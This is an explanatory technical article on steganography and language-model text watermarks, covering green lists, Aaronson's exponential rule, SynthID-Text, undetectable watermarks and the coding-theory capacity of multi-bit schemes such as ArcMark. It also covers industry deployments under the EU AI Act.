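*Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) proves the law for such hosts. The relative entropy is roughly proportional to m²/n, and is about 0.03m²/n bits in this example. If m grows faster than √n, a warden who just counts ones will eventually make almost no mistakes. If m grows more slowly, every test becomes useless. A sender who also conveys information by choosing which bits to change can send a message longer by a factor of about log n, but the rate per symbol still tends to zero.

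*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to hosts in which each symbol depends on the one before, as long as the embedder changes symbols independently of one another. Experiments on real images support the law. Filler reports that for one method of hiding data in JPEG images, the message size that kept a detector's error rate constant grew as the image size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54. Ker states in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010) that the law holds only if the key's length grows at least in proportion to the message's, since otherwise the warden can detect even messages of the size the law allows.

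The law no longer applies if the distributions match exactly. In the example, the sender could encode the encrypted message so that 40% of its bits were ones. If the host's bits are independent, the sender could then replace all of them without leaving a trace, hiding 0.97 bits of the message in each. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the conflict between square-root and linear results largely to disagreement about which methods are realistic. For a photograph, exact matching would require knowing every dependence between pixels.

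A language model's probabilities are known, however, so a sender who uses one to write the letters can match its distribution without writing drafts and discarding them. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) still uses both Cachin's criterion and the computational definition of Hopper and colleagues for such text. Distortion-free watermarks also aim to match the model's distribution. The covert capacity that Guo and colleagues derived for diffusion language models allows a deviation that shrinks to zero as blocks grow.

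Entropy still sets a limit. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, say that the low entropy of large language models' output severely restricts how much it can hide. Cachin's caution also still applies, because P is now the distribution of the model's own text. A warden who expects letters written by a prisoner may become suspicious of machine-written ones even if they hide nothing.

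## How do language-model watermarks work?

Companies now watermark text on a large scale by using a secret key to make some of a language model's random choices. Most use methods derived from three designs published between 2022 and 2024: the green list, Aaronson's exponential rule and SynthID-Text's tournament. Each design has a different way of using the key to choose tokens, which determines how much the watermark changes what the model writes.

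### The shared design

Before each token, the embedder feeds the secret key and the last few tokens of the text into a pseudorandom function. The output is the shared randomness, a set of numbers that anyone with the key can compute and that look random to everyone else. The embedder uses these numbers and the model's next-token distribution to pick the next token. The last few tokens change as the text grows, so each position normally gets fresh numbers.

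The detector takes a text and the key. At each position, it recomputes the numbers from the preceding tokens and scores how well the next token fits them. It then averages the scores and labels the text as watermarked if the average exceeds a threshold. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* that the score does not depend on the next-token distribution. The detector therefore needs neither the model nor the prompt.

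The numbers depend on nearby tokens and not on the position in the text, so the detector can also test an excerpt. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends a window of five tokens, made up of four tokens of context and the one that follows. Replacing a single token then corrupts up to five scores. A shorter window means fewer corrupted scores, but it also repeats the same numbers more often, because short phrases such as "one of the" recur frequently.

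### A token and a coin

The theory describes these rules as couplings. Suppose that the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.8 and "overcast" 0.2, and that the shared randomness is one fair bit. The detector expects "grey" when the bit is 0 and "overcast" when it is 1. The following joint distribution makes the token agree with the bit as often as possible:

| | Bit 0 | Bit 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
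| "grey" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "overcast" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, the embedder always writes "grey". If it is 1, the embedder writes "overcast" with probability 0.4 and "grey" otherwise. A reader without the key sees "grey" 80% of the time, which is the probability the model assigned to it. But the token agrees with the bit 70% of the time, compared with 50% for text written without the key.

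With two equally likely tokens, the chosen token could always agree with the bit. If the model were certain of "grey", the token would agree with the bit half the time whatever the embedder did, so the detector could do no better than guess. Tsur and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for a distortion-free watermark on a single token.

Tsur (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Driven Watermarking of Large-Language Models*, generalizes the example. The designer fixes a score in advance for every pair of a token and a random value. At each step, the embedder looks for the coupling with the highest average score. This is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving goods between given sources and destinations at the lowest cost.

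### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list method in 2023. At each position, the shared randomness splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and then draws the token as usual. The detector counts green tokens, which make up about half of an unmarked text if the lists are of equal size.

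Suppose the factor is 7 and the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. Half the time, both are on the same list and their probabilities don't change. Otherwise, the green one has a probability of 7/8. Overall, the chosen token is green with probability ¼ + ½ × 7/8, or about 0.69. Among 64 such tokens, the detector would find about 44 green ones instead of 32. The standard deviation for unmarked text is 4, so the excess is three standard deviations.

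The drawback is *bias*, meaning that the model's probabilities change even after averaging over all possible lists. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%. If the correct answer is red and the wrong one is green, the wrong one's probability rises to 6.6%. Averaged over all lists, it rises to 2.2%. In coupling terms, the method preserves the distribution of the shared randomness but not that of the token. A smaller factor reduces the bias but also weakens the evidence.

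The green list started the current wave of research, and Tsur and colleagues still use it as a baseline. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 account of a new watermark by the French AI company Mistral, treats the green list as an early method that biases the text.

### Aaronson's exponential rule

Aaronson's rule, from his work at OpenAI in 2022, removes this bias. The shared randomness gives each possible token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token the probability pᵢ, the embedder picks the token with the largest value of

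rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose "grey" has probability 0.8 and is assigned the random number 0.5, while "overcast" has probability 0.2 and is assigned 0.9. The embedder raises each number to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and chooses the token with the largest result, so an unlikely token needs a very high number to be chosen. Here the results are 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 for "grey" and 0.9^5 = 0.59 for "overcast", so the embedder writes "overcast".

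The rule selects each token exactly as often as the model would. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) also has the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ, where ln is the natural logarithm. This second quantity behaves like the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of pᵢ. If several such clocks start together, the probability that a given clock rings first is proportional to its rate. The rates add up to 1, so the rule selects token i with probability pᵢ. Tsur describes an equivalent version, in which the embedder adds a kind of random noise named after the statistician Emil Gumbel to the logarithms of the probabilities and selects the token with the largest result. Many papers therefore call the rule "Gumbel-max".

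The detector gives a token whose number is r the score −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to 1. In unmarked text, r is independent of the choice of token, so the score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, it picks the one with the larger number. That token's score is therefore the larger of two independent exponential values, each with mean 1. The two values sum to 2 on average, and the smaller averages 0.5 because the minimum of two such values has twice the rate of one. This leaves an average of 1.5 for the larger.

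Over 64 such tokens, unmarked text scores 64 on average and marked text scores 96. The standard deviation for unmarked text is √64 = 8, so the averages are four standard deviations apart. Unmarked text scores 96 or more about once in 4,500 times, which is more often than under a normal distribution because exponential scores have a long upper tail. Marked text reaches 96 only about half the time, so a detector that should rarely miss a mark needs a lower threshold or more text.

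A token with a probability of 1 is chosen whatever its random number is, so its score averages 1, just as in unmarked text. It adds nothing to the marked text's average lead, but its random variation still enters the total and makes the watermark harder to detect. If 192 such tokens are mixed in with the 64 useful ones, the marked text is still 32 points ahead on average, but the standard deviation doubles to 16, so the lead falls to two standard deviations. When the choice is between a token with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.01, the average score is 1.048, and a lead of four standard deviations takes about 6,900 such tokens.

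Once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed, this coupling determines the next token, and it uses all of that token's entropy for the mark. Mistral's 2026 watermark still draws every token with this rule, but adds a way of varying the key.

### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a knockout tournament to choose each token. In every round, the shared randomness gives each token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.

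1. The software draws a set of candidates from the model's next-token distribution. The same token may appear several times.
2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score advances, and a coin toss settles ties.
3. The winners meet in new pairs, with fresh scores for the second round, and so on until one token is left.

Suppose there are two rounds and the four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "grey". In the first round, "overcast" scores 1 and the other words score 0, so "overcast" beats the first "grey", while "windy" ties with the second "grey" and wins a coin toss. In the second round, "windy" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so the embedder writes "windy".

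Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 keys, one for each round. Thirty rounds would require about a billion candidates, but the software can instead compute how each round changes the whole distribution. If the tokens that score 1 have a total probability of G, a round multiplies the probability of each of them by 2 − G and that of every other token by 1 − G.

The next table shows a choice between "grey" and "overcast", where the model's original probability for "grey" is 0.8. It compares the probability of "grey" after one round with its probability under a green list that multiplies by 7.

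| Shared randomness | How often | Green list | One tournament round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both words alike | ½ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Favours "grey" | ¼ | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Favours "overcast" | ¼ | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

In the tournament, "grey" gains as much probability under one set of scores as it loses under the other, so its average probability is exactly the one the model assigned. The same holds in every later round. The tournament therefore couples the token with the shared randomness while preserving the model's own distribution, which the green list does not preserve.

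A simple detector averages the scores of the text's tokens across all rounds. For unmarked text, the expected average is one half. If the text contains 64 choices between two equally likely tokens, one round puts the expected average for marked text two standard deviations above one half, and three rounds put it 3.1 above. Each later round adds less, because earlier rounds have already pushed most of the probability onto one token. Hugging Face describes a detector that learns from examples how to weigh the evidence, and suggests training it on at least 10,000 texts, some marked and some not, for each watermark configuration.

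### What does it mean to preserve quality?

Developers often cite user tests as evidence that watermarking does not reduce the quality of text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind watermarked part of the output of Google's chatbot Gemini. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked text. A watermark with a small bias could still pass such a test. Users who rate answers one at a time would also be unlikely to notice if the same question kept producing the same answer.

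A watermark is distortion-free for a single response if the whole text has the same probability as it would without the watermark, averaged over all keys. This is a mathematical property and does not depend on what users notice. It is Cachin's criterion for perfect security, applied to one message. A sampling rule that is correct for each token is not enough to guarantee it. If a response repeats the phrase "the coin shows" ten times, a method that derives its random numbers from the previous four tokens may reuse the same numbers each time, so ten supposedly independent tosses have the same result. The published SynthID-Text method avoids this by leaving a token unmarked when its context has already occurred.

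However, a company uses one key for many responses, and a user can compare them. With Aaronson's rule and a single key, a user who asks for a coin toss 20 times in the same words gets the same result every time. An unmarked model that tossed fairly would give 20 matching results about once in 500,000 attempts. Each response has the right distribution when averaged over keys, but the 20 responses are not independent.

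The newest watermarks are designed to restore some of the variety. OpenAI announced one called textGrain in October 2026. Its first author, Xiang Li, gives a simplified example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. The model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 0.7, and the other half lower it to 0.3. The average is still 0.5, but under any one key the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the mutual information between the token and the key is 0.12 bits. The designer can control this trade-off by limiting how much entropy the watermark may use up.

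Mistral instead keeps several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one for each request. If there are 64 keyrings and each independently decides a fair coin flip, the share of heads over many requests will usually be within a few percentage points of one half. The keyring used for a text is unknown at detection, so the detector has to allow for all of them. In Mistral's own tests, on outputs of 256 tokens and with a target of one false positive in 1,000, the detector found 91–95% of the marked texts. This was a higher share than for SynthID-Text and textGrain at a comparable loss of variety.

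A user could still notice the mark with either remedy. In Li's example, a user could make the model write a fixed phrase and then choose between "warm" and "cold", 1,000 times. If the user then changed an irrelevant word in the phrase, the window of preceding tokens would change, and the count of "warm" might fall from about 700 to about 300.

*Undetectability* rules out such experiments. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) describes a watermark as undetectable if it is infeasible to tell the marked model from the original, even for a user who makes many queries and adapts each one to the earlier answers. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir formulated this requirement in 2023 and showed how to meet it if one-way functions exist. Like Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's definition of secure steganography, it assumes that the observer has limited computing time.

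Their method avoids reusing random numbers. The software writes tokens as strings of bits and at first samples them in the ordinary way, without a mark. Once the probability of the exact text so far falls below a tiny threshold, such as 2^(−128), the software uses that opening in place of the short window. For each new bit, the pseudorandom function combines the opening with the key and a counter to give a number between 0 and 1. The software writes a 1 if that number is no larger than the model's probability for a 1.

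Two responses share random numbers only if they have the same opening. Among a billion responses, the probability that any two openings match is below 1 in 10^20. If no opening repeats, anyone without the key can't tell the numbers from fresh random ones. The detector has to try different start and end points for the opening, and one changed word in the opening prevents it from recomputing the numbers for the text that follows. A short window survives editing better because it can recur, but a suspicious user can exploit that recurrence.

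### Which companies mark their text?

Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Other large providers followed in 2026 because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise the material as artificial. According to the law firm Bristows, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a voluntary way to comply and has around 190 signatories, according to Anthropic.

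Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would mark their text using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic places this method in a family that goes back to Aaronson's proposal. Every reported that, as of August, Anthropic had not published the exact settings. The marking applies worldwide because Anthropic had no lasting way to restrict it to one region. The Next Web (2026) notes that the law exempts standard editing such as grammar correction, but Claude's output is marked even then.

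The limits Anthropic lists match what the arithmetic predicts. A short passage contains few choices, so it provides little evidence. Factual text has even fewer choices. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code often has to be exact, so the mark is sparser there, although comments leave more room. If Claude just corrects the grammar of someone's essay, the mark can affect only the corrections. A detectable mark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

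By early December 2026, all 19 models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* supported text watermarks. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, or the settings that exclude unlikely tokens.

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's prototype and took a narrower approach with textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, in the EU within weeks. Business customers using its API can turn the mark on anywhere, but it is off by default. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.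 OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

Most people still can't check a text for Anthropic's or OpenAI's mark. Stellman (2026) made this point about Claude's mark in November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and for selected businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector case by case. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because it could miss marks or give false positives. Google's open-source release lets developers mark and test the output of their own models, but doesn't include the keys for Gemini.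 Hugging Face advises developers to keep their own keys private too, since anyone who obtains them may be able to imitate the mark.

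## Does Gel'fand-Pinsker coding apply to text that a model generates?

Gel'fand-Pinsker coding applies directly when someone inserts a mark by changing words in a finished text. A language model has no finished text to change, and researchers disagree about whether the classical theory still covers this case. The answer affects a watermark's capacity, which in one simple example ranges from about a quarter of a bit to one bit per token, depending on which classical assumptions still hold.

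### Marking a finished text

Suppose an essay has seven places where either of two synonyms would do, such as "big" or "large". For each place, a secret key determines which word stands for 0 and which for 1, so the seven word choices form a seven-bit host. With the Hamming scheme described earlier, an editor can embed any three-bit message by changing at most one word. The decoder needs the key and the list of synonyms, but not the original essay.

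Editing a finished essay to embed a watermark is public watermarking in the classical sense. The essay is the state, which the editor reads in full before changing anything, and the distortion is the number of words changed. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, by He and colleagues, connects the limits of watermarking existing text to the Gel'fand-Pinsker problem and dirty-paper coding.

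However, counting changed words is a crude measure of quality. Changing "big house" to "large house" and changing "strong tea" to "powerful tea" each replace one word, but only "powerful tea" would sound odd to a reader. A language model's probabilities reflect that difference, and a watermark applied during generation can use them.

### What changes when the model writes the text

Watermarking text as a model generates it puts four classical assumptions in doubt: that a host exists beforehand, that the encoder has access to the whole block, that the decoder has the source's statistics, and that quality means closeness to the host.

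Text watermarked during generation has no unmarked original, unlike a photograph that is marked after it is taken, because the watermark influences the choice of every token. *Distributional Information Embedding* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares classical embedding to writing on dirty paper, and marking during generation to "generating dirty paper in real time". The model's next-token distribution does exist before each token is chosen.

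The embedder has only one next-token distribution at a time. To compute the distribution that would follow each possible next token, it would have to run the model about 100,000 times, and to look one token further, about 10 billion times. Rejection sampling on complete texts would avoid this, but only for very short messages. The embedder's choices also affect the text that comes later, whereas marking one pixel of an image leaves the next pixel unchanged. For example, writing "Once upon" makes "a time" almost certain.

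The classical decoder must know the statistics of the host to test for typical sequences. Someone who finds a text online usually has neither the prompt nor the model, so they can't compute the probabilities from which the text was sampled. According to Tsur and colleagues, language-model watermarking differs from earlier information-theoretic schemes because the detector doesn't know these probabilities and the text is marked token by token.

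Generated text has no host, so its quality can't be measured by closeness to an original. Tsur and colleagues instead measure how well an observer without the key can guess whether a token is marked, when both cases are equally likely. The best observer is right with probability ½ + ½V, where V is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the marked distribution averaged over the shared randomness. A distortion-free watermark makes V zero, so the observer can do no better than chance. This is the warden's test from steganography, applied to a single token.

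### Inside or outside the classical theory?

He and colleagues conclude that marking during generation "falls outside the scope of these classical results". One reason, according to He, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, is that an embedder that works during generation has many more designs to choose from. It chooses a joint distribution for the text and the shared randomness, whereas conventional embedding modifies one existing text, typically without a model of its source.

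Atefeh Gilani and colleagues take the opposite view in *ArcMark*. They treat the next-token distribution as the state of a channel. At each step the embedder learns the state and writes a token, and the decoder sees the token but not the state. Shannon solved this problem in 1958, but without the constraint that the embedder must preserve the model's distribution.

Both views are defensible because they concern different parts of the theory. The watermarking theorems that limit distortion from a host do not apply to generated text, but the underlying coding methods do not require a host. The writer of a memory with stuck cells has no original contents to preserve, and the state only restricts what the writer can store. A next-token distribution imposes a similar restriction, since a token with probability zero is as unavailable as the wrong value in a stuck cell. Unlike the memory writer,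 the embedder must also use each available token as often as the model would.

### Capacity when the embedder sees one step at a time

Let Q be the next-token distribution at a given step. It varies from step to step, and *ArcMark* assumes that its values are independent draws from a fixed source. The embedder learns each one only when it is time to write the token, and the decoder never learns it. Under these assumptions, the capacity of a distortion-free watermark is

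R = max I(W;X),

where X is the token. The maximum is over the distribution of W, which must be independent of Q, and over functions x(w,q) such that the token x(W,q) has the distribution q for every q. W is a strategy in Shannon's sense, because it specifies which token to write for each next-token distribution that might come up.

The embedder and the decoder also share fresh random values at every step. The embedder combines these with the message to choose W, so that each strategy is chosen with the right frequency whatever the message. The proof shows that this mixing does not reduce capacity, because the decoder can undo it.

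Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, numbered 1 to 4, and at each step the model is choosing between two of them with equal probability. All six pairs are equally common. The best code uses two strategies, "write the lower number" and "write the higher number":

| Available tokens | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower" writes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
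| "Higher" writes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each strategy applies half the time, so both tokens in every pair appear with probability ½, which matches the model's distribution. A 1 can come only from "lower" and a 4 only from "higher", so each conveys one bit. These two tokens make up half the text. A 2 comes from "lower" two-thirds of the time, and a 3 comes from "higher" two-thirds of the time, so each conveys just 1 − h(1/3) = 0.082 bits. The average is 0.541 bits per token.

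No strategy does better than "lower" or "higher". The constraint fixes how often each token appears overall, so the embedder can only make the token as predictable as possible for someone who knows the strategy. A strategy can write any one token for at most three of the six pairs, and any two tokens together for at most five. "Lower" and "higher" each reach both limits.

With N tokens in the vocabulary and all pairs equally common, the capacity is

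log N + Σ p_t log p_t,

where p_t = 2t/[N(N − 1)] and t runs from 1 to N − 1. It falls from 1 bit when N = 2 to 0.279 bits when N is very large. Each choice still has one bit of entropy, but the decoder doesn't know which token the model could have written instead. Token 500 in a vocabulary of 1,000 could almost equally well be the lower or the higher of its pair.

### Capacity when the embedder sees a whole block

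Some newer models do not write strictly from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, computing distributions for many positions at once. Guo and colleagues idealise this by letting the embedder see every next-token distribution in a block before it writes anything. If S is the distribution at one position and the positions are independent, the capacity is

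C = max [I(U;X) − I(U;S)].

This is the Gel'fand-Pinsker formula, with the written token X as the channel's output. The maximum is over all p(u|s) and p(x|u,s) that keep the joint distribution of S and X the same as it was without the watermark. The proof combines binning with a technique that keeps the distribution of the whole block close to the model's.

For the example with pairs of tokens, Guo and colleagues divide the vocabulary into two equal sets, say {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and let U be the set that contains the token. In four of the six pairs, the tokens are in different sets, so the embedder can choose U freely. In the other two, U is fixed. This is equivalent to the stuck memory with a third of its cells stuck, so the rate is 1 − ⅓ = 0.667 bits per token. With a very large vocabulary, half the pairs fall within one set and the rate is 0.5. An embedder that used the same two sets without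 looking ahead would get 1 − h(1/6) = 0.350 bits per token for the four-token vocabulary.

The figures of 0.667 and 0.5 are not the capacity, however. They are the best rates when U has only two possible values. If the available tokens are 1 and 2, the embedder can still choose between them, but this scheme makes no use of that choice. Setting U = X instead gives

I(X;X) − I(X;S) = H(X|S),

which is 1 bit in the example, whatever the size of the vocabulary. No choice of U can exceed this. I(U;X) is at most I(U;S) + I(U;X|S), so the difference in the formula is at most I(U;X|S), which in turn is at most H(X|S). The capacity in the theorem is therefore always the average entropy of the next-token distributions.

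A code like the earlier one for stuck cells comes close to this limit. A block of 100 tokens from the four-token vocabulary has 2^200 possible sequences, which the embedder and the decoder sort at random into the same 2^90 groups, one for each 90-bit message. The model allows 2^100 sequences in this block, so each group holds about 1,000 allowed sequences. The embedder picks one of them at random from the message's group, and the decoder looks up which group the sequence belongs to without knowing which pairs of tokens were available.

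Comparing 0.541 with 0.667 therefore understates the value of seeing ahead. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the two figures are equal, so the same comparison would show no gain. The true gain is 0.333 bits per token with a vocabulary of three, 0.459 with four, and 0.721 with a very large vocabulary.

The code also shows why Guo and colleagues allow a small deviation from the model's distribution. If the embedder encrypts the message, all groups are equally likely, but some contain slightly more allowed sequences than others, so each sequence in those groups is slightly less likely. In the example, the total variation distance over the whole block is about 1.2%. It tends to zero as blocks grow, if the rate stays below capacity.

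The theorem is difficult to apply to an actual diffusion model because the model recomputes its distributions after filling in each blank, so the tokens in a block are not independent. Guo and colleagues tested a practical code on LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, using two blocks of eight tokens and keeping only the 20 most likely sequences for each block. The code carried 0.375 bits per token when the average entropy was 0.5, with fewer than 10% of the bits wrong. They report that longer texts require too much computation, because the number of possible states grows exponentially from block to block.

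Their decoder also needs, for every block, the set of distributions that the embedder might have been given and the probability of each, though not the distributions it was actually given. Guo and colleagues treat this information as public and describe the setting as an intermediate case between full access to the model and none. The scheme may suit a company that watermarks its own synthetic training data, but not a reader checking an anonymous essay.

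### Capacity when the decoder knows the distribution

If the decoder knows the distribution the text came from, the embedder can use all of that distribution's entropy. He et al. (2025) prove this for tokens drawn independently from one distribution. The highest rate for a distortion-free watermark is the entropy of that distribution, which is 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

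Their code numbers the texts that the model is likely to write. Suppose there are four equally likely texts, numbered 0 to 3, and the key selects the number 1. To send message 3, the embedder subtracts 3 from 1, modulo 4, and writes text 2. The decoder subtracts 2 from 1, again modulo 4, and recovers 3. Someone without the key sees each text a quarter of the time, whatever the message. In effect, the embedder encrypts the message with a one-time pad and translates the result into text.

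Long texts of independent tokens nearly all have about the same probability, so the same method works for them, and lossless compression algorithms can do the numbering. The embedder and the decoder must both know the distribution so that they number the texts in the same way. *ArcMark* makes this point when it contrasts its capacity with the entropy-based rate. The code must also leave some combinations of text and key unused, so the decoder rarely finds a message in unmarked text. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, this uses up about 20 bits, whatever the length of the text.

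*Fundamental Trade-Offs* extends the result to sources in which each token may depend on all earlier ones, as long as the source's statistics stay the same over time. The limit is then the entropy rate, the average entropy of a token given everything before it. According to the paper, this limit matches the classical capacity of steganography without noise or an active opponent.

A watermark can carry more information if it may distort the token distribution. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 and its only alternative has probability 0.1. Without distortion, the watermark can carry at most 0.469 bits per token. Changing the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 raises this limit to 0.722 bits, but the new distribution has a relative entropy of 0.064 bits per token from the original. Over 1,000 such tokens this adds up to 64 bits, enough for an observer who knows the original distribution to notice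 the change.

The following table compares the three results for the example with pairs of tokens:

| | *ArcMark* | Guo and colleagues | He and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder sees | The current distribution | All distributions in the block | The distribution of the whole text |
| Decoder knows | How the distributions vary, but not which ones occurred | How the distributions vary, but not which ones occurred | The distribution itself |
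| Shared key | Unlimited | 0.667 bits per token at N = 4 | 1 bit per token |
| Match with the model | Exact, averaged over keys | Deviation tends to zero | Exact, averaged over keys |
| Bits per token, N = 4 | 0.541 | 0.667 achieved, capacity 1 | 1 |
| Bits per token, large N | 0.279 | 0.5 achieved, capacity 1 | 1 |

The figures for *ArcMark* are low because of two limits together: the embedder can't see ahead, and the decoder doesn't know the pair of alternatives at each step. A decoder that knew each pair could read one full bit from every token even if the embedder worked one step at a time. An embedder that saw the whole block could reach the same rate even if the decoder didn't know the pairs. Both limits apply when an ordinary chatbot embeds the watermark and the detector doesn't have the prompts.

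### A code on a circle

ArcMark is also the name of a practical code that spreads the whole message over all the tokens instead of assigning each bit to particular tokens. At each step, the shared randomness supplies random coefficients. The embedder multiplies the message bits by these coefficients and adds the results, modulo a fixed number, to get the code symbol for that step. This is a *random linear code*, and two different messages produce largely unrelated sequences of symbols.

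To turn a symbol into a token, the embedder places symbols and tokens on the same circle. For example, a vocabulary of 12 tokens could sit on a clock face, one at each hour, in an order that the key reshuffles at every step. The model gives "grey", at 2 o'clock, and "overcast", at 7 o'clock, a probability of one half each. The code symbol is 3 and the key adds a random shift of 5, so the target is 8 o'clock. The embedder writes "overcast", the nearer of the two. The 12 possible shifts are equally likely, and each word is nearer to the target for six of them, so each appears half the time.

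If the probabilities are unequal, always choosing the nearest token would make some tokens come up too often and others too rarely. The embedder instead solves the optimal transport problem from the previous section, matching targets to tokens so that the average distance on the circle is as small as possible and each token keeps its probability. If "overcast" had a probability of 0.2, it would get 2.4 of the 12 targets. The embedder would always write it when the target was 7 or 8 o'clock, and occasionally when it was 6 or 9.

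The decoder finds "overcast" at 7 o'clock, subtracts the shift of 5, and gets 2, which is close to the true symbol, 3. It does this for every token and then compares the results with the symbol sequence of every possible message. The average distance is 3 hours for a wrong message and, if every choice is between two equally likely tokens, about 2 hours for the right one. Over 300 such tokens, the distances add up to about 600 for the right message and about 900, give or take 30, for a wrong one. The decoder picks the message with the smallest total.

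Gilani and colleagues prove that a version of this code reaches capacity in the example with pairs. That version adds a small fixed offset to avoid ties and uses a logarithmic score instead of the plain distance. In their experiments, they used the plain distance, which worked about as well and doesn't require the decoder to know anything about the model's probabilities.

### How well does it work?

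*ArcMark* reports tests on three open models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, which continued news articles for up to 300 tokens while embedding messages of one to four bytes. The tests measured *message accuracy*, the share of texts from which the decoder recovered every bit. Every bit matters if the message is a customer number, because one wrong bit would identify the wrong customer. If each bit is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 32 bits of a four-byte message are right only 72% of the time.

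The main comparison was with BiMark, an earlier distortion-free method that embeds one bit per token. BiMark adjusts each token's distribution in several small steps, each with its own green list, and its decoder recovers each message bit by majority vote. These are the message accuracies for two-byte messages, in per cent, from 1,000 trials per model:

| Tokens | Llama3-8B, ArcMark | Llama3-8B, BiMark | Qwen3-8B, ArcMark | Qwen3-8B, BiMark |
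|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.8 | 15.3 | 46.6 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 90.3 | 53.0 | 80.5 | 39.5 |
| 200 | 97.0 | 85.6 | 91.6 | 73.7 |
| 300 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 83.1 |

ArcMark's advantage is greatest in short texts and grows with the length of the embedded message. At 100 tokens, it carries 0.16 bits per token with about 90% reliability on Llama3-8B. Nobody knows how close this is to the limit, because how to evaluate the capacity formula for a real model's distributions is still an open problem. The 0.279-bit figure applies only to the artificial case of two equally likely tokens. The tests excluded several other distortion-free methods because they had no public code.

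The decoder scores every possible message, which limits how long the message can be. A four-byte message has 4.3 billion possible values, and scoring them all on 300 tokens takes over a trillion comparisons. Each additional byte multiplies the work by 256. *ArcMark* suggests that a watermark could carry the user's prompt, but even a short prompt would need a code with a faster decoder.

ArcMark had little effect on text quality. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a distortion-free watermark should leave it unchanged on average. With two-byte messages on Llama3-8B, ArcMark's perplexity after 50 tokens was 6.18, the same as for unmarked text. After 300 tokens it was 5.16, compared with 5.37 for unmarked text and 5.77 for BiMark. ArcMark's 4% drop relative to unmarked text is more than twice its standard error. A likely cause is that ArcMark derives its random values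 from the previous three tokens, so a repeated phrase produces the same values again and makes further repetition more likely.

*SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ArcMark on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. With an eight-bit message embedded in its output, the model solved 274 of 300 school mathematics problems and 109 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Without a watermark, it solved 272 and 110.

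### Exact on average or for every key?

Kim and colleagues object that such schemes match the model's distribution only on average over keys. They ask that the distribution of the watermarked text stay close to the model's for each key and each message.

With an exact match for every key, the token would have the same distribution whatever message the embedder wanted to send, so the capacity would be zero. Kim and colleagues also prove that the capacity tends to zero as the permitted total variation distance does. For two equally likely tokens and a decoder that knows both tokens, a permitted distance of 0.05 allows probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which carry 0.007 bits per token. A distance of 0.15 allows 0.066 bits, and the full bit requires a distance of 0.5.

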